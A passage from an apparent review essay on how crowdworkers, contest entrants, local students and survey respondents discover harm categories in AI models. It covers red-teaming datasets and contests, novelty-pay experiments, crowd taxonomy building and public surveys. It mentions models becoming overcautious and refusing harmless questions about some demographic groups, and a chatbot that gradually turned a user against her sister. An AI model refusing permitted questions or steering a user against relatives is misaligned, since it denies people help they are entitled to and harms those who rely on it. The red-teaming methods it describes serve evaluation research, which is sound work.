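The workers did ask about weapons and drugs, but Anthropic could not tell whether a worker who asked for bomb-making instructions knew enough to judge the answer. The success ratings on such subjects therefore measure how dangerous an answer looked to someone who may have known no chemistry. Ganguli and colleagues suggested hiring specialist organisations for these subjects, or letting workers mark the conversations that need an expert. Marking would be cheap and easier for workers than judging the chemistry, but it would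 still miss answers whose danger only an expert would suspect.

### The cost of leaving "harmful" undefined

In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited a related Anthropic dataset, Helpful and Harmless. For its harmlessness portion, crowdworkers had again tried to elicit harmful replies without being given a definition of harm. Developers have used the dataset, and with it the workers' idea of harm, to train more than 200 models.

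The auditors used K-means clustering to sort the workers' requests into ten topics: racist language, theft, other illegal activities, harmful pranks, offensive language, sexual content, privacy, violence, drugs, and "Irrelevant". In K-means, the researcher sets the number of groups and the program assigns each text to the group whose average it most resembles, so the number of topics was partly the auditors' choice. A handful of requests about an unusual harm would end up inside a larger neighbouring group, so the method is good for describing what most workers did but poor at finding rare new categories.

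The "Irrelevant" group contained requests unlikely to lead to harm, such as a question about whether time flows only forward. Elsewhere in the data, one worker asked what the assistant would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while others asked about bestiality and violent crime. Chehbouni and colleagues blame the missing definition and object that the dataset gives a silly question the same weight as a violent one. The vague instructions probably contributed, but a worker paid by the task might type something irrelevant to finish quickly, which a definition would not have prevented. The data are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

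The auditors also read about 4,200 of the replies that workers had preferred as less harmful. They rated only 11.8% as acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless because the model had failed to give a useful answer, and 43.7% were harmful but preferred because the alternative was worse. Workers could not record that both replies were bad, so their choices are poor evidence of what they considered harmless.

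The crowd's idea of harm also had side effects. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness portion of the data than in the helpfulness portion. Models that Chehbouni and colleagues trained on the data could become overcautious, refusing harmless questions more often when the questions mentioned certain demographic groups.

Defining harm exactly in red-teaming instructions may make attacks less successful. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote the instructions from five real exercises for people, including Anthropic's, to make 45 versions. An AI attacker generated 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm explicitly and more often when they included examples. Very general and very specific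 descriptions of the risk both led to higher success rates than descriptions in between.

These results give some support to Anthropic's open instructions, at least for eliciting harm. However, people may respond to instructions differently from an AI attacker. A high success rate can also come from repeating the same harm, and the experiment did not count new categories. Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 228 exercises and automated methods, 38 of which relied on people, and concluded that instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. Even Anthropic's workers had a list of example topics, so they were less free than the missing definition suggests.

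### Adversarial Nibbler

Researchers at Google, MLCommons and several universities organised Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest for testing image generators. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) report on the first round, which ran from July to October 2023.

The organisers advertised on social media and on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, and held six hackathons, some of them at universities. They offered places on a leaderboard and a chance to publish at an academic workshop instead of pay. 214 people tried the system and 88 submitted something. Website statistics suggest that more than half were in North America and almost none in Africa.

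Participants looked for requests that seemed innocent but produced a harmful image. This is closer to what an ordinary user might run into by accident than to an open attempt to make a model misbehave. For each request, the site showed up to 12 images from several models. The participant picked a harmful one and either chose from four preset harms or ticked "Other" and described the harm in a text box.

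The 88 participants submitted 1,518 request-image pairs, 566 of which came from one person. Fourteen professional raters trained in safety annotation checked the submissions, with five raters checking each one. The table shows how many images received each label, and an image could have more than one.

| Harm | Participants | At least 1 of 5 raters | At least 3 of 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit imagery | 821 | 828 | 769 |
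| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
| Violent or graphic imagery | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Hate symbols, hate groups and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |
| Other harms | 94 | 278 | 38 |

The professional raters largely confirmed the nudity and much of the violence, but a majority vote would have removed almost every stereotype report. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experiences shape what they see as a stereotype, and acknowledge that the raters were probably less diverse than the participants. The format may have contributed too. A participant who asked for a doctor and got 12 white men could see a pattern that a rater checking just one of those pictures would miss. The labels can't show which explanation matters more, so it would be a mistake to treat the 407 reports as false alarms.

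The scoring probably steered people towards familiar harms as well. A submission earned points according to how many raters found the request safe and the image unsafe. The organisers then multiplied each participant's total by a creativity score that rewarded varied subjects and kinds of failure, but an image that no rater recognised as unsafe still earned no points.

After reading the text-box answers, the organisers announced two new categories, both of them attack strategies. One relies on gaps in a model's knowledge of religion, culture and history, and some of its results could count as harms in their own right. Some images showed believers breaking the rules of their religion, and others showed how poorly the models represented African and Asian landmarks. These images could have formed a new harm category, but the organisers classed them by how participants had obtained them.

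### Local crowds with the same form

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) later gave almost the same form to a very different crowd of students at universities in Mangalore and Phagwara in India, Cape Coast in Ghana and Kano in Nigeria. The students received training in AI safety and attended workshops on how pictures might get local symbols and customs wrong. Lecturers supervised them and checked their submissions. Payments to the universities averaged $120 to $150 per participant. The project collected 26,139 requests paired with images, and the most common harm was stereotypes and bias.

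The researchers looked for new harms in the comments students wrote when they chose "Other" for the harm type or attack strategy. About 15% of submissions had such comments. For each region, a language model grouped the submissions into 60 clusters of up to ten requests. Two researchers then read the clusters, ignored the model's names for them, and wrote their own categories. Much of what they found was familiar from bias research, such as local dishes replaced by Western fast food, or ordinary Indian streets shown as poor and dirty.

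The less familiar harms concerned local norms. Some images broke religious rules, for instance by showing people wearing sandals inside a temple. Others ignored laws or customs. One showed Indian children greeting an elder with a handshake, when the student had expected them to touch the elder's feet. A third group showed omens or broken taboos, such as a monitor lizard in an Indian house and Ga fishermen at sea on a Tuesday in Ghana. None of these fits the form's four preset harms well. They are the clearest new harm categories to come out of any of these exercises, although the researchers defined the categories from cases the students described.

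This category is hard to use because testers who don't know about a norm, such as the one about fishing on Tuesdays, can't write a prompt to test it. The category therefore needs a list of local norms. It also mixes two kinds of case. The children's greeting was a mistake, because the student had asked for a respectful one. In other cases, the student asked for a scene that local norms forbid and the model drew it accurately. Refusing every such request would block many pictures that other people consider harmless, and Rastogi and colleagues leave open what a model should do.

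A written form can miss harms that people will raise in conversation. Nigerian students wrote comments on only 0.3% of submissions, compared with 21% in Ghana, and the researchers left Nigeria out of this analysis. Payment alone can't explain the gap, since both universities paid by the prompt. Nigerian participants evidently had such harms to report, because in a workshop they had objected to a picture of a cat's eye over the association between cats and witchcraft.

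The project used local crowds, but it also added training, supervision and monthly feedback on which submissions were novel and which were repetitive, and any of these could have helped produce the new categories. The clustering step could also have hidden further categories. The two researchers saw only part of the material, because the clusters held at most 600 requests per region, and they warn that the language model may have missed themes from outside Western culture. The participants were all students, so they were probably younger, better educated and more exposed to Western media than their neighbours.

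The work also had a human cost. In Phagwara, where the project paid for a counsellor, about 39% of the students used the service.

### DEF CON and later contests

The best-known live exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. More than 2,000 visitors tested chatbots from several companies in 50-minute sessions. They earned points by completing challenges the organisers had set in advance, on subjects such as misinformation, bias and security. A visitor who noticed something else had little reason to pursue it in the time left. The event could show whether a varied crowd could produce known harms, but it was poorly suited to finding unknown ones.

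OpenAI came closer to rewarding discovery in August 2025, when it opened a Kaggle contest with $500,000 in prizes. It asked entrants to find previously unreported flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model that anyone can download, and suggested topics that included deception and sabotage. A new flaw may still belong to an old harm category, as when an entrant finds an unreported way for a model to deceive people. Organizers who wanted new categories would have to ask for them and have judges compare each entry with a specified list of existing ones.

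Other recent contests have mostly kept to known targets. Feffer and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise linked to the UK's AI Security Institute whose instructions named a risk area and divided it into subcategories. The Zindi contest in African languages also produced mainly familiar categories. Preset targets make entries easier to score and compare, which matters when there is prize money, but they also largely determine what a contest can find.

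### The objection that the public comes too late

In all these exercises, participants tested models that someone else had already built. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conducted 26 interviews and observed three public events for *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. They object to this arrangement as an imbalance of power, because the public can point out a system's faults but has no say in its purpose or how developers build it. A participant can report that a companion chatbot gave a cruel reply, for example, but the exercise gives her no way to argue that the company shouldn't market it to lonely teenagers.

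Organisers can answer that the results do affect later models. Anthropic used its workers' choices between replies to train some of the safer versions that the crowd later attacked. Quaye and colleagues add that private red-teaming shuts the public out of deciding which safeguards are adequate, whereas an open contest produces data that anyone can use. Singh and colleagues grant that public events teach people how these systems fail.

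The reply is fair but incomplete. Anthropic's workers influenced the later models only by choosing the worse of two model responses, and the company decided what to do with those choices. Publishing the data lets outsiders criticise a model, but the developer doesn't have to take their criticism into account.

The objection also bears on which harms a crowd can find. Red-teaming participants try to make a model fail, usually in a short session, but many harms happen over weeks or months to people who want ordinary help. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues, "Nobody knows how to red-team for normal users." The woman whose chatbot turned her against her sister was not trying to make it fail, and a 50-minute session would have been far too short to reveal the harm.

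## Experiments that asked crowds for something new

Most red-teaming exercises rewarded people for getting a model to misbehave, and a slight variation on an old attack could earn as much as a new idea. A few researchers have instead asked people specifically to find something new or to create categories. The two oldest experiments come from outside AI safety. In one, crowdworkers built taxonomies of ordinary advice, and in the other they looked for errors that a classifier's builders had not foreseen.

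### Taxonomies built in 20-second tasks

Defining categories normally requires knowing the whole list. In *Cascade*, Chilton, Little and colleagues (2013) tried to remove that requirement by dividing the work into tasks of about 20 seconds, so that no worker had to see the whole taxonomy. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk five cents a task.

The first attempts went badly. When workers could edit a shared taxonomy freely, it soon became too long to read quickly, and they had trouble deciding what to do next. When workers compared category names, some thought "air travel" meant the same as "flying", while others thought it was broader. When they had to find categories that fitted at least two of the items on the screen, they chose vague ones such as "good tips". Workers did better when they looked at a single item and suggested a category name for it.

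The final procedure starts from single items:

1. Five workers each suggest a category for each item.
2. Five workers choose the best suggestion for each item. Any suggestion with at least two votes survives.
3. Workers check every item against every surviving category. If at least two of five think a category fits, five workers look at it again alongside the item's other possible categories, and four of them must agree.
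4. A program deletes categories with fewer than two items. If two categories share more than 75% of their items, it deletes the smaller one. If more than 75% of a small category's items also belong to a larger one, it makes the small category a subtype.
5. Items that fit no category, or only very large ones, go back to the first step.

The thresholds are low for suggesting a category and high for applying it, which suits rarely noticed harms.

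Chilton and colleagues tested Cascade on answers to three Quora questions, about editing one's own writing, working on side projects when tired, and travelling. They paid four information architects, who organise content for a living, $25 an hour to build taxonomies from the same answers. They then counted how many categories had a match in at least one expert's taxonomy.

| | Editing (22 tips) | Side projects (67 tips) | Travel (100 tips) | Average |
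|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd categories that an expert also named | 47% | 50% | 53% | 50% |
| Expert categories that another expert also named | 32% | 70% | 64% | 55% |

The crowd's average was 91% of the experts' average. That is impressive for people who each saw only a fragment of the material, but the comparison slightly favours the crowd because each crowd category could match any of four expert taxonomies, while each expert's category could match only three. Chilton and colleagues also judged the matches themselves.

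The half of the crowd's categories that no expert named matters more for finding new harms. Some may have been useful distinctions that all four experts missed, and others may have been worthless. The researchers did not ask the experts to judge these categories, so the experiment measured how often the crowd repeated the experts' ideas but not how often it improved on them.

The crowd's taxonomies also contained an average of about 18.5 structural mistakes per 100 categories. In the taxonomy about side projects, "commitment" became a subtype of "prioritising" because most tips about commitment were also about prioritising. Similarly, if most harm reports about chatbots encouraging hostility towards a relative also described flattery, the program might file the hostility under flattery, although a developer would need different tests for each.

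Step 4 is an even bigger obstacle to finding rare harms because it deletes any category with only one item. The woman's complaint about her sister would lose its category unless somebody else had sent in a similar story. In the invented collection of 1,000 harm reports, Cascade would delete 12 of the 40 categories because they contained one report each. A developer could avoid this by sending single-item categories to an expert instead.

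Chilton and colleagues' crowd took about six times as long as the average expert and cost $369 for the three taxonomies, compared with $171 for one expert. *Crowdsourcing Multi-Label Classification for Taxonomy Creation* (2013) describes an improved version of the method, Deluge, which produced taxonomies of comparable quality using less than 10% of the original labour in the most expensive step.

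Sorting travel tips takes only common sense, but some collections of harm reports will require more than that. Chilton's *Adaptive Crowd Algorithms for Open-Ended Problems* (2016) describes a later system she built, Frenzy, which used a crowd of experts to group accepted conference papers into sessions. A developer would probably also need experts to sort harm reports about chemistry or medicine.

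### Paying people to find a classifier's confident errors

Cascade's workers sorted material that other people had written, whereas in *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) asked workers to find the material themselves. The researchers were testing two classifiers, programs that flag web pages with hate speech or adult content so that advertisers can avoid them. A classifier gives each page a confidence score. Its builders can check the pages with doubtful scores, but they have no obvious reason to check a page that it passes with 100% confidence. The researchers called confident mistakes "unknown unknowns".

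Random checks are an inefficient way to find these mistakes. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, and the classifier is wrong about 5% of hateful pages and 5% of harmless ones. Among 20,000 pages, 20 contain hate speech and the classifier misses one. A reviewer would have to read 20,000 pages, on average, to find one miss, and would also come across about 1,000 harmless pages that the classifier had wrongly flagged.

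Attenberg and colleagues instead paid Mechanical Turk workers one cent for every five web addresses and up to 50 cents for each one that the classifier got wrong. People the researchers trusted checked the submissions. It took several attempts to get the incentives right. At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers began showing them the classifier's answer immediately. Workers then concentrated on harmless pages that the classifier flagged, which were much easier to find than hate speech it missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about all of them. In response, the researchers split the two kinds of error into separate tasks and paid the largest bonuses for pages where the classifier was wrong but nearly certain.

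For comparison, student interns checked pages chosen at random from each band of confidence scores, a common way to look for errors. In the hate speech test, the classifier had mislabeled 9% of the pages the interns checked and 27% of the pages the workers submitted. For adult content, the figures were 16% and more than 25%. A quarter of the errors the workers found were pages that the classifier had passed as harmless with 100% confidence.

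The percentages overstate the workers' efficiency. A worker could check the classifier's answer on many pages and submit only the promising ones, whereas the interns' figures included every page they checked. Attenberg and colleagues did not compare the cost of each error found. The high share of confident mistakes among the workers' submissions is stronger evidence for the method, since most errors in the random checks were ones the classifier was unsure about.

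The errors that the workers found probably also had features in common, because a new classifier trained on them alone could distinguish missed offensive pages from wrongly flagged harmless ones fairly well. Classifiers trained on the workers' finds did poorly on the errors from the random checks, and vice versa, so the two methods found different kinds of error.

These results show that people without special training can find what a system's builders have overlooked. But the experiment started from a given definition of hate speech and assumed that people would agree on the right answer for each page. The paper mentions hatred of dwarves as a rare but real form of hate speech. A worker who found such pages would have exposed a gap in the classifier, and perhaps a new subtype, but the pages would still belong to an existing category. The experiment also compared the crowd with random checks,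 not with experts who had the same tools and the same reason to search.

Later researchers gave people more help with searching for failures or grouping the ones they found. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* (2019) describes a task where workers see a simple rule that approximates the model's confident predictions and try to find exceptions to it. In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) gave crowd reports to ten AI practitioners. The practitioners, not the crowd, identified the groups of related failures, and further data from those groups improved the models.

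### Paying for novelty in red-teaming

Beat the Machine paid more for serious errors, but it did not pay people to find errors unlike those others had already submitted. Two experiments from 2025 added that incentive to the red-teaming of a chatbot. In *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) tested whether paying for new failures would produce a wider range of them. They had argued for careful design of such incentives a year earlier in a policy brief, *Using Market Design to Improve Red Teaming of Generative AI Models*.

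The researchers recruited 521 people for the first experiment in April and 554 for the second in July, all US residents on the paid research platform Prolific. They preregistered both experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Participants had three chats with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small language model, and tried to make it produce harassing replies. They could write whatever they liked, and the researchers suggested no topics. OpenAI's automated moderation tool scored each reply from 0 (not harassing) to 1 (very harassing).

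The researchers assigned participants at random to a control group, whose bonus depended only on harassment, or to a novelty group, whose bonus also depended on how different the chatbot's replies were from earlier ones. To measure the difference, they converted each reply into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so one can think of each text as a point on a map, with related texts close together. The novelty score is the distance from the new reply to the nearest earlier one:

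novelty = smallest distance to any earlier reply, rescaled to between 0 and 1

If a new reply lies 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 away from three earlier replies, its distance before rescaling is 0.1, because being close to one earlier reply is enough to make it unoriginal. The same reply will usually score lower late in the experiment than at the start, when there are fewer earlier replies to compare it with. Rehse and colleagues allowed for this in their statistical tests.

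The bonuses followed these formulas:

control group: pay = fixed sum + bonus × harassment

novelty group: pay = fixed sum + bonus × harassment × novelty

In April, novelty scores ran from 0 to 1, so people in the novelty group could earn at most as much as the control group for an equally harassing reply. They might have put in less effort because the pay was worse. In July, the researchers rescaled novelty scores to run from 1 to 2, so the novelty group would earn at least as much. The table gives the bonus for a reply with a harassment score of 0.8, as a multiple of the basic bonus, assuming the July novelty score was the April score plus 1.

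| Reply | Control group | Novelty group, April | Novelty group, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats an earlier reply (novelty 0) | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Fairly new (novelty 0.5) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The July formula removed the pay disadvantage, but it also made novelty optional. A participant could ignore the novelty score and still earn as much as someone in the control group, whereas in April a copied reply earned no bonus.

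### Why paying for novelty backfired

Rehse and colleagues' main measure, novelty-weighted harm, was harassment multiplied by novelty. They took each participant's best reply from each chat and averaged the results. The control group did better than the novelty group in both experiments, with p-values of 0.025 in April and 0.037 in July, although the researchers had expected the opposite. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the incentive had no effect.

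These p-values come from one-sided tests, which the researchers ran after finding no support for their original prediction. Testing for a difference in either direction would roughly double them, to about 0.05 and 0.07. Similar results in two experiments make chance a less likely explanation, but the evidence is still moderate. Rehse and colleagues also don't report the size of the difference, so a developer can't tell how much damage the novelty incentive did.

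The loss came mainly from harassment. The novelty group was significantly less successful at eliciting it, and the best replies they got were only slightly more novel, a difference that could easily have been chance. Many participants already found it difficult to get a highly harassing reply, and the researchers think pursuing two goals at once made the task too hard. The two groups sent similar numbers of messages, so there is little sign that the novelty group gave up.

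The results look better for novelty pay when the researchers exclude replies that were barely harassing. At every minimum level of harassment they tried, the novelty group's remaining replies were significantly more novel in both experiments, and at some levels their average novelty-weighted harm was also higher. This may encourage developers who have no use for harmless replies. However, excluding those replies weakens the random assignment. If the harder task made less skilled participants fail more often, the novelty group's remaining replies would come disproportionately from its most skilled members.

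The researchers also measured the diversity of each group's texts by their average distance from the group's centre. The novelty group's messages to the chatbot were slightly but significantly more diverse than the control group's, while the chatbot's replies showed no consistent difference. The novelty group had evidently found more varied ways to ask without getting a wider range of harmful answers, which is a problem if the purpose is to discover harms.

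The novelty group also moved towards different subjects from the control group, but didn't cover a much wider range of them. Rehse and colleagues suggest that participants may have shared ideas about what would be novel. This is another form of the shared error that limits majority votes, since people who all try to be original can make the same choice. The score showed participants only how unusual their last reply was, not which subjects nobody had tried.

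They make two sensible proposals that they did not test: telling participants which areas need more attention, and asking them to look for new subjects first and elicit harassment afterwards. They also conclude that recruiting skilled red-teamers is essential, although they did not compare skilled participants with unskilled ones.

A third result is that, for each euro of bonus, the novelty group produced more novelty-weighted harm than the control group in April and less in July. Much of this follows from the pay formulas. In the table above, the three fairly new replies are equally harassing and equally novel, but the organisers pay 0.4 for one, 0.8 for another and 1.2 for the third. The novelty group would therefore have done better on this measure in April even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

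All of these findings are provisional because the September 2025 text is an unfinished draft, with placeholders for several tables and analyses. It gives the number of recruits as 521 and 554 but elsewhere mentions "over 200 participants", without explaining the difference. No later version appears to be public. In June 2026, Valet's *Working Papers* page did not list the paper by name but listed "Turing markets", unfinished work by the same three researchers that may continue the project.

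### Why a distant reply is not a new harm category

Even if the novelty incentive had worked perfectly, it would not have produced new harm categories, because every successful reply was harassment by design. A reply that insults a football referee and one that mocks a neighbour's cooking may have embeddings that are far apart because their subjects differ. Both are harassment, so neither meets the condition that a new category must not be a subtype of an existing one.

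The score can also miss a harm that really is new. The chatbot's final draft of the woman's message to her sister might read, "I think it's best if we don't speak for a while." Thousands of polite messages about family quarrels resemble it, so its novelty score would be low. The harm lies in how the conversation developed over two months and in the fact that the chatbot never asked for the sister's side, but the embedding of that one reply captures neither.

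The harassment score adds a further limit, because the organisers paid only for harm that the moderation tool detected. A participant who found a subtle form of harassment that the tool missed would have earned almost nothing. Beat the Machine, by contrast, paid its workers the most when the automatic classifier was confidently wrong and a human reviewer confirmed the mistake. That method is much better for finding harms that existing tools miss, though it costs more and the final results take longer.

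Even for familiar harms, results can depend on the choice of automatic evaluator. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and applied evaluators from them to the same outputs. The evaluators sometimes rated the same reply differently, partly because some count anything short of a refusal as harmful and others count only replies that could plausibly cause harm. A contest that pays by such a score may therefore reward different discoveries depending on which evaluator the organisers chose.

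Embeddings can still save human effort. Organisers could use them to find near-copies and choose a varied set of reports for people to read. A person would still have to decide whether any of those reports described a new category.

### The missing comparison between crowds and experts

No published randomised experiment appears to have compared the harm categories that crowds propose with those that experts propose. Cascade came close to this comparison, but it categorised travel tips and similar advice. The novelty experiments had random assignment, but all their participants came from the same crowd.

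Comparing the results of existing exercises is a poor way to measure what expertise adds. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, participants ranged from crowdworkers to licensed professionals, but instructions, pay and length also varied, with some exercises lasting thirty minutes and others up to two weeks. If doctors found more in two weeks than volunteers found in half an hour, the extra time might explain most of the difference.

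Some studies have involved both experts and laypeople without testing what each group could discover. In *Effectiveness of ChatGPT in explaining complex medical reports to patients* (2024), five clinicians and eight laypeople looked for problems in ChatGPT's explanations of mock cancer reports. Cancer doctors had examined answers to 184 questions and developed the categories of problem before the laypeople took part. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) presents nine main categories and 69 subcategories that both experts and members of the public reviewed. The finished list can't show which categories either group would have thought of without the other.

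People with direct experience of a harm complicate the comparison between crowds and experts. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 people who had faced prejudice in South Korea for attending universities outside Seoul. The participants used their knowledge of this prejudice to design attacks on chatbots, and some of the work caused them stress. They had no professional training in the subject, but they knew far more about it than a typical crowdworker. Because all the participants had this background, the study can't show how many of their findings outsiders would have missed.

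A fair test is possible even though a researcher can't randomly assign people to be experts. Crowdworkers, people with relevant experience and professional experts could each read randomly chosen conversations from the same collection, with the same instructions and time, and describe any harms in their own words. Judges who didn't know who had written each proposal would then check it against a named list. The researcher would also have to decide whether to give each group the same number of people or the same budget. At the rates Chilton and colleagues paid in 2013, $1,000 bought 40 hours of an information architect's time or about 119 hours of crowd work, so a crowd might find more harms for the same money even if each member found fewer.

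## Surveys of what the public foresees and misses

Researchers can also ask people which harms they expect from AI, without having them attack a model. Respondents can describe harms that would take months to develop, and researchers can compare the answers with an expert list. This comparison is a weaker check than giving crowds and experts the same task, but it is much easier to do. Of the four studies here, two recruited paid participants on Prolific, one recruited a sample that matched the US population, and one used university students.

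### Harms that people imagine for themselves

Mun, Jiang and colleagues, in *Particip-AI* (2024), recruited 300 US residents on Prolific, 30 from each of ten groups defined by ethnicity and age, and 295 answered. Participants read about two imaginary technologies. "Tech-X" resembled the chatbots of the time, while "Tech-X 10", set five to ten years in the future, had expert knowledge and could connect to other devices. They listed tasks for each and picked the one they thought AI would change most. They then described in their own words how AI for that task could harm people if it were misused or failed, and what harm would follow if nobody ever developed it.

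Three of the researchers read about a quarter of the answers and independently wrote codebooks, which are lists of labels with definitions. They merged these into one and had GPT-4 apply it to the other three quarters. On 78 sets of answers that the researchers also coded, their agreement with GPT-4 (kappa) was 0.66 for harms from misuse and 0.67 for harms from failure. GPT-4 therefore applied the labels fairly reliably, but the codebook had no specific label for harms that appeared only in the answers not used to write it.

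The table gives some of the harms and the share of participants who named each one.

| Harm | From misuse | From failure |
|---|---|---|
| Financial trouble | 16.3% | 20.7% |
| Physical harm | 12.9% | 23.7% |
| Manipulation | 12.9% | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 12.5% | 10.8% |
| Mental harm | 12.2% | 9.5% |
| Over-reliance on AI | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| Distrust of institutions | 5.8% | 5.4% |
| Distrust of AI | 5.1% | 5.8% |
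| Social isolation | 2.4% | 4.4% |
| Slower science | 0.7% | 3.1% |

Mun and colleagues compared participants' answers with an expert taxonomy that Solaiman and others published in 2023. The two overlapped, but participants also raised harms that the taxonomy lacked or covered in less detail, including distrust of AI, distrust of institutions and stalled progress. Participants seldom mentioned environmental harm or the labour behind training data, both of which the experts discussed.

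Only about 17 people named distrust of institutions as a result of misuse, so a majority vote would have discarded it. But it is doubtful that distrust is a new harm category for testing models. A patient may stop trusting doctors after an AI system gives her a wrong diagnosis, but a tester would look for the wrong diagnosis, which existing tests of medical advice can cover. Distrust and stalled progress build up from many outputs. They may be good reasons to take a known failure more seriously, but they don't help anyone write a prompt that existing tests lack.

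When asked about never developing the technology, some participants named harms that a list of bad outputs can't include. About a quarter of participants foresaw people losing access to information or help, such as translation for immigrants, while 17% saw no harm. Developers could use such answers when deciding how often a model should refuse, since an overcautious model also withholds help.

### Failures that people notice and failures they overlook

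Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, looked more directly for gaps in the public's knowledge. In August 2025 they surveyed 960 US residents on Prolific about failure modes, which are recurring ways that an AI system, its developers or its users cause harm. They took 12 failure modes from a taxonomy that several of the researchers had earlier developed from publicly reported incidents, and wrote two short scenarios for each, all about a fictional AI tool called Waso.

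In one scenario, a user asks Waso for nut-free recipes because a friend has an allergy, and it suggests one that includes a cereal with nuts. The researchers classed this as a failure of common-sense reasoning. In another, which represents problematic data collection, Waso mentions that the user hasn't been on a trip for months, although the user hasn't recently told it this.

Eight experts in responsible AI checked the classification, with four reading each scenario. Each expert first chose the failure modes that best explained what had happened, then read the researchers' explanation and said whether it was plausible. For 21 of the 24 scenarios, at least three of the four experts agreed with the researchers. The researchers reclassified two others under the failure mode that most experts had chosen. One of these, in which Waso reproduces long excerpts from a paywalled news article, now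 counts as problematic data collection. The researchers settled the last by discussing the experts' comments among themselves.

The figure of 21 probably overstates how clear the scenarios were. The experts had seen the intended answer before they rated it, and accepting a plausible explanation is easier than arriving at it unaided. Four scenarios also had a second failure mode that at least three experts picked on their own.

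Each participant received one scenario. Half of them read only the situation, such as cooking for the friend with the allergy, and proposed something that could go wrong, without a list to choose from. The other half also read what Waso did and rated how likely it was to happen in real life. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

Among participants who had to imagine the failure, 27.8% of answers mentioned poor or unsatisfactory output, such as wordy replies, and 26.7% mentioned hallucination (false statements presented as fact). Only two of the 24 scenarios were written to illustrate hallucination, so it would have made up about 8% of answers if everyone had named the intended failure. Participants rarely mentioned malicious use, problematic data collection, uses the developer had not anticipated, or developers' failure to explain what a model can't do.

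Li and colleagues conclude that people know the failures they can see in an output but are often unaware of those that begin with the developer's choices. Consistent with this, people who didn't use generative AI raised data collection more often than users did, and one non-user said the technology was built on theft and plagiarism. Non-users may have avoided it because of such concerns, so using a product more doesn't necessarily teach people about all its harms.

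But participants may have known about problems they didn't mention. They were asked for one thing that could go wrong, so someone who knew about both false statements and data collection could reasonably have chosen the false statements. Most scenarios also put the participant in the role of the user, which the researchers acknowledge may have discouraged answers about malicious use. The results section doesn't include a score of the answers against the experts' labels, and such a score would be hard to interpret because someone who has read only that a friend is coming to dinner can correctly foresee a different failure from the one the researchers had in mind.

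Participants who read about a failure usually thought it likely, especially when it came from how people use AI. Everyone who read about students getting Waso to write their essays rated it very likely. The failures people judged most likely were not the ones they most often came up with on their own. This gives some support to asking raters directly about a suspected harm once someone has described it, although a high rating doesn't prove that the raters are right.

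About 93% of the participants used generative AI, and 85% had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of US adults in a Pew Research Center survey. Prolific's users tend to know more about technology than the general public, and the recruitment notice's title mentioned generative AI. People who rarely use chatbots might have named fewer faulty outputs and more of the problems that Li and colleagues' participants overlooked.

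What the public overlooks can also change quickly. In Mun and colleagues' survey, under 2% of answers about either kind of harm mentioned the environment. When Li and colleagues asked for opinions on AI's overall impact, 11.6% did, and they suggest that media coverage may have raised awareness. The questions were too different for a precise comparison, but a harm that only experts discuss may become common knowledge within two years.

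### How the situation suggests the harm

When people explained their opinion of AI's overall impact, they mostly mentioned broad harms, such as job losses (12.8% of answers) and the loss of creativity or critical thinking (10.4%). The scenarios elicited a much wider range of harms, including physical injury, lost money and trouble at school or work.

The harm participants foresaw depended more on the situation than on the type of failure. Li and colleagues used a second scenario about common-sense reasoning, in which Waso tells someone preparing a trivia night that no African country begins with K. Participants worried about wasted time and false beliefs in this scenario and about bodily injury in the allergy scenario, although the researchers had classed both as the same failure mode. In both scenarios, participants foresaw much the same consequences whether or not they had read what Waso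 did.

An organiser who wants a wide range of proposals should therefore describe ordinary situations instead of asking about AI in general. But a scenario also limits what people will think of. The word "allergic" almost gives away the answer, and the researchers based many of their scenarios on previously reported incidents. Some of the variety in the answers came from the researchers' choice of scenarios. A survey meant to find unfamiliar harms would do better to let participants supply the situations as well, as Mun and colleagues did.

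### Letting participants extend the questionnaire

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, which runs public consultations on AI, held one of its "Alignment Assemblies" in which respondents could add items for others to judge (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). It recruited 1,000 people who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. OpenAI agreed in advance to consider the results and respond to them.

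The organisers used a wiki-survey, a questionnaire that grows while people are answering it. Participants completed a sentence about making AI safe that broke off after "I want to make sure". The survey worked as follows:

1. The organisers wrote 92 statements, so that the earliest participants would have something to vote on.
2. A participant saw two statements side by side and voted for the one she preferred, then did the same with further pairs.
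3. She could also submit a statement of her own.
4. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, and hateful or irrelevant statements, and reworded some that were hard to follow.
5. The remaining submissions joined the pool, where later participants voted on them alongside the originals.
6. The software ranked all the statements by how often they won and lost.

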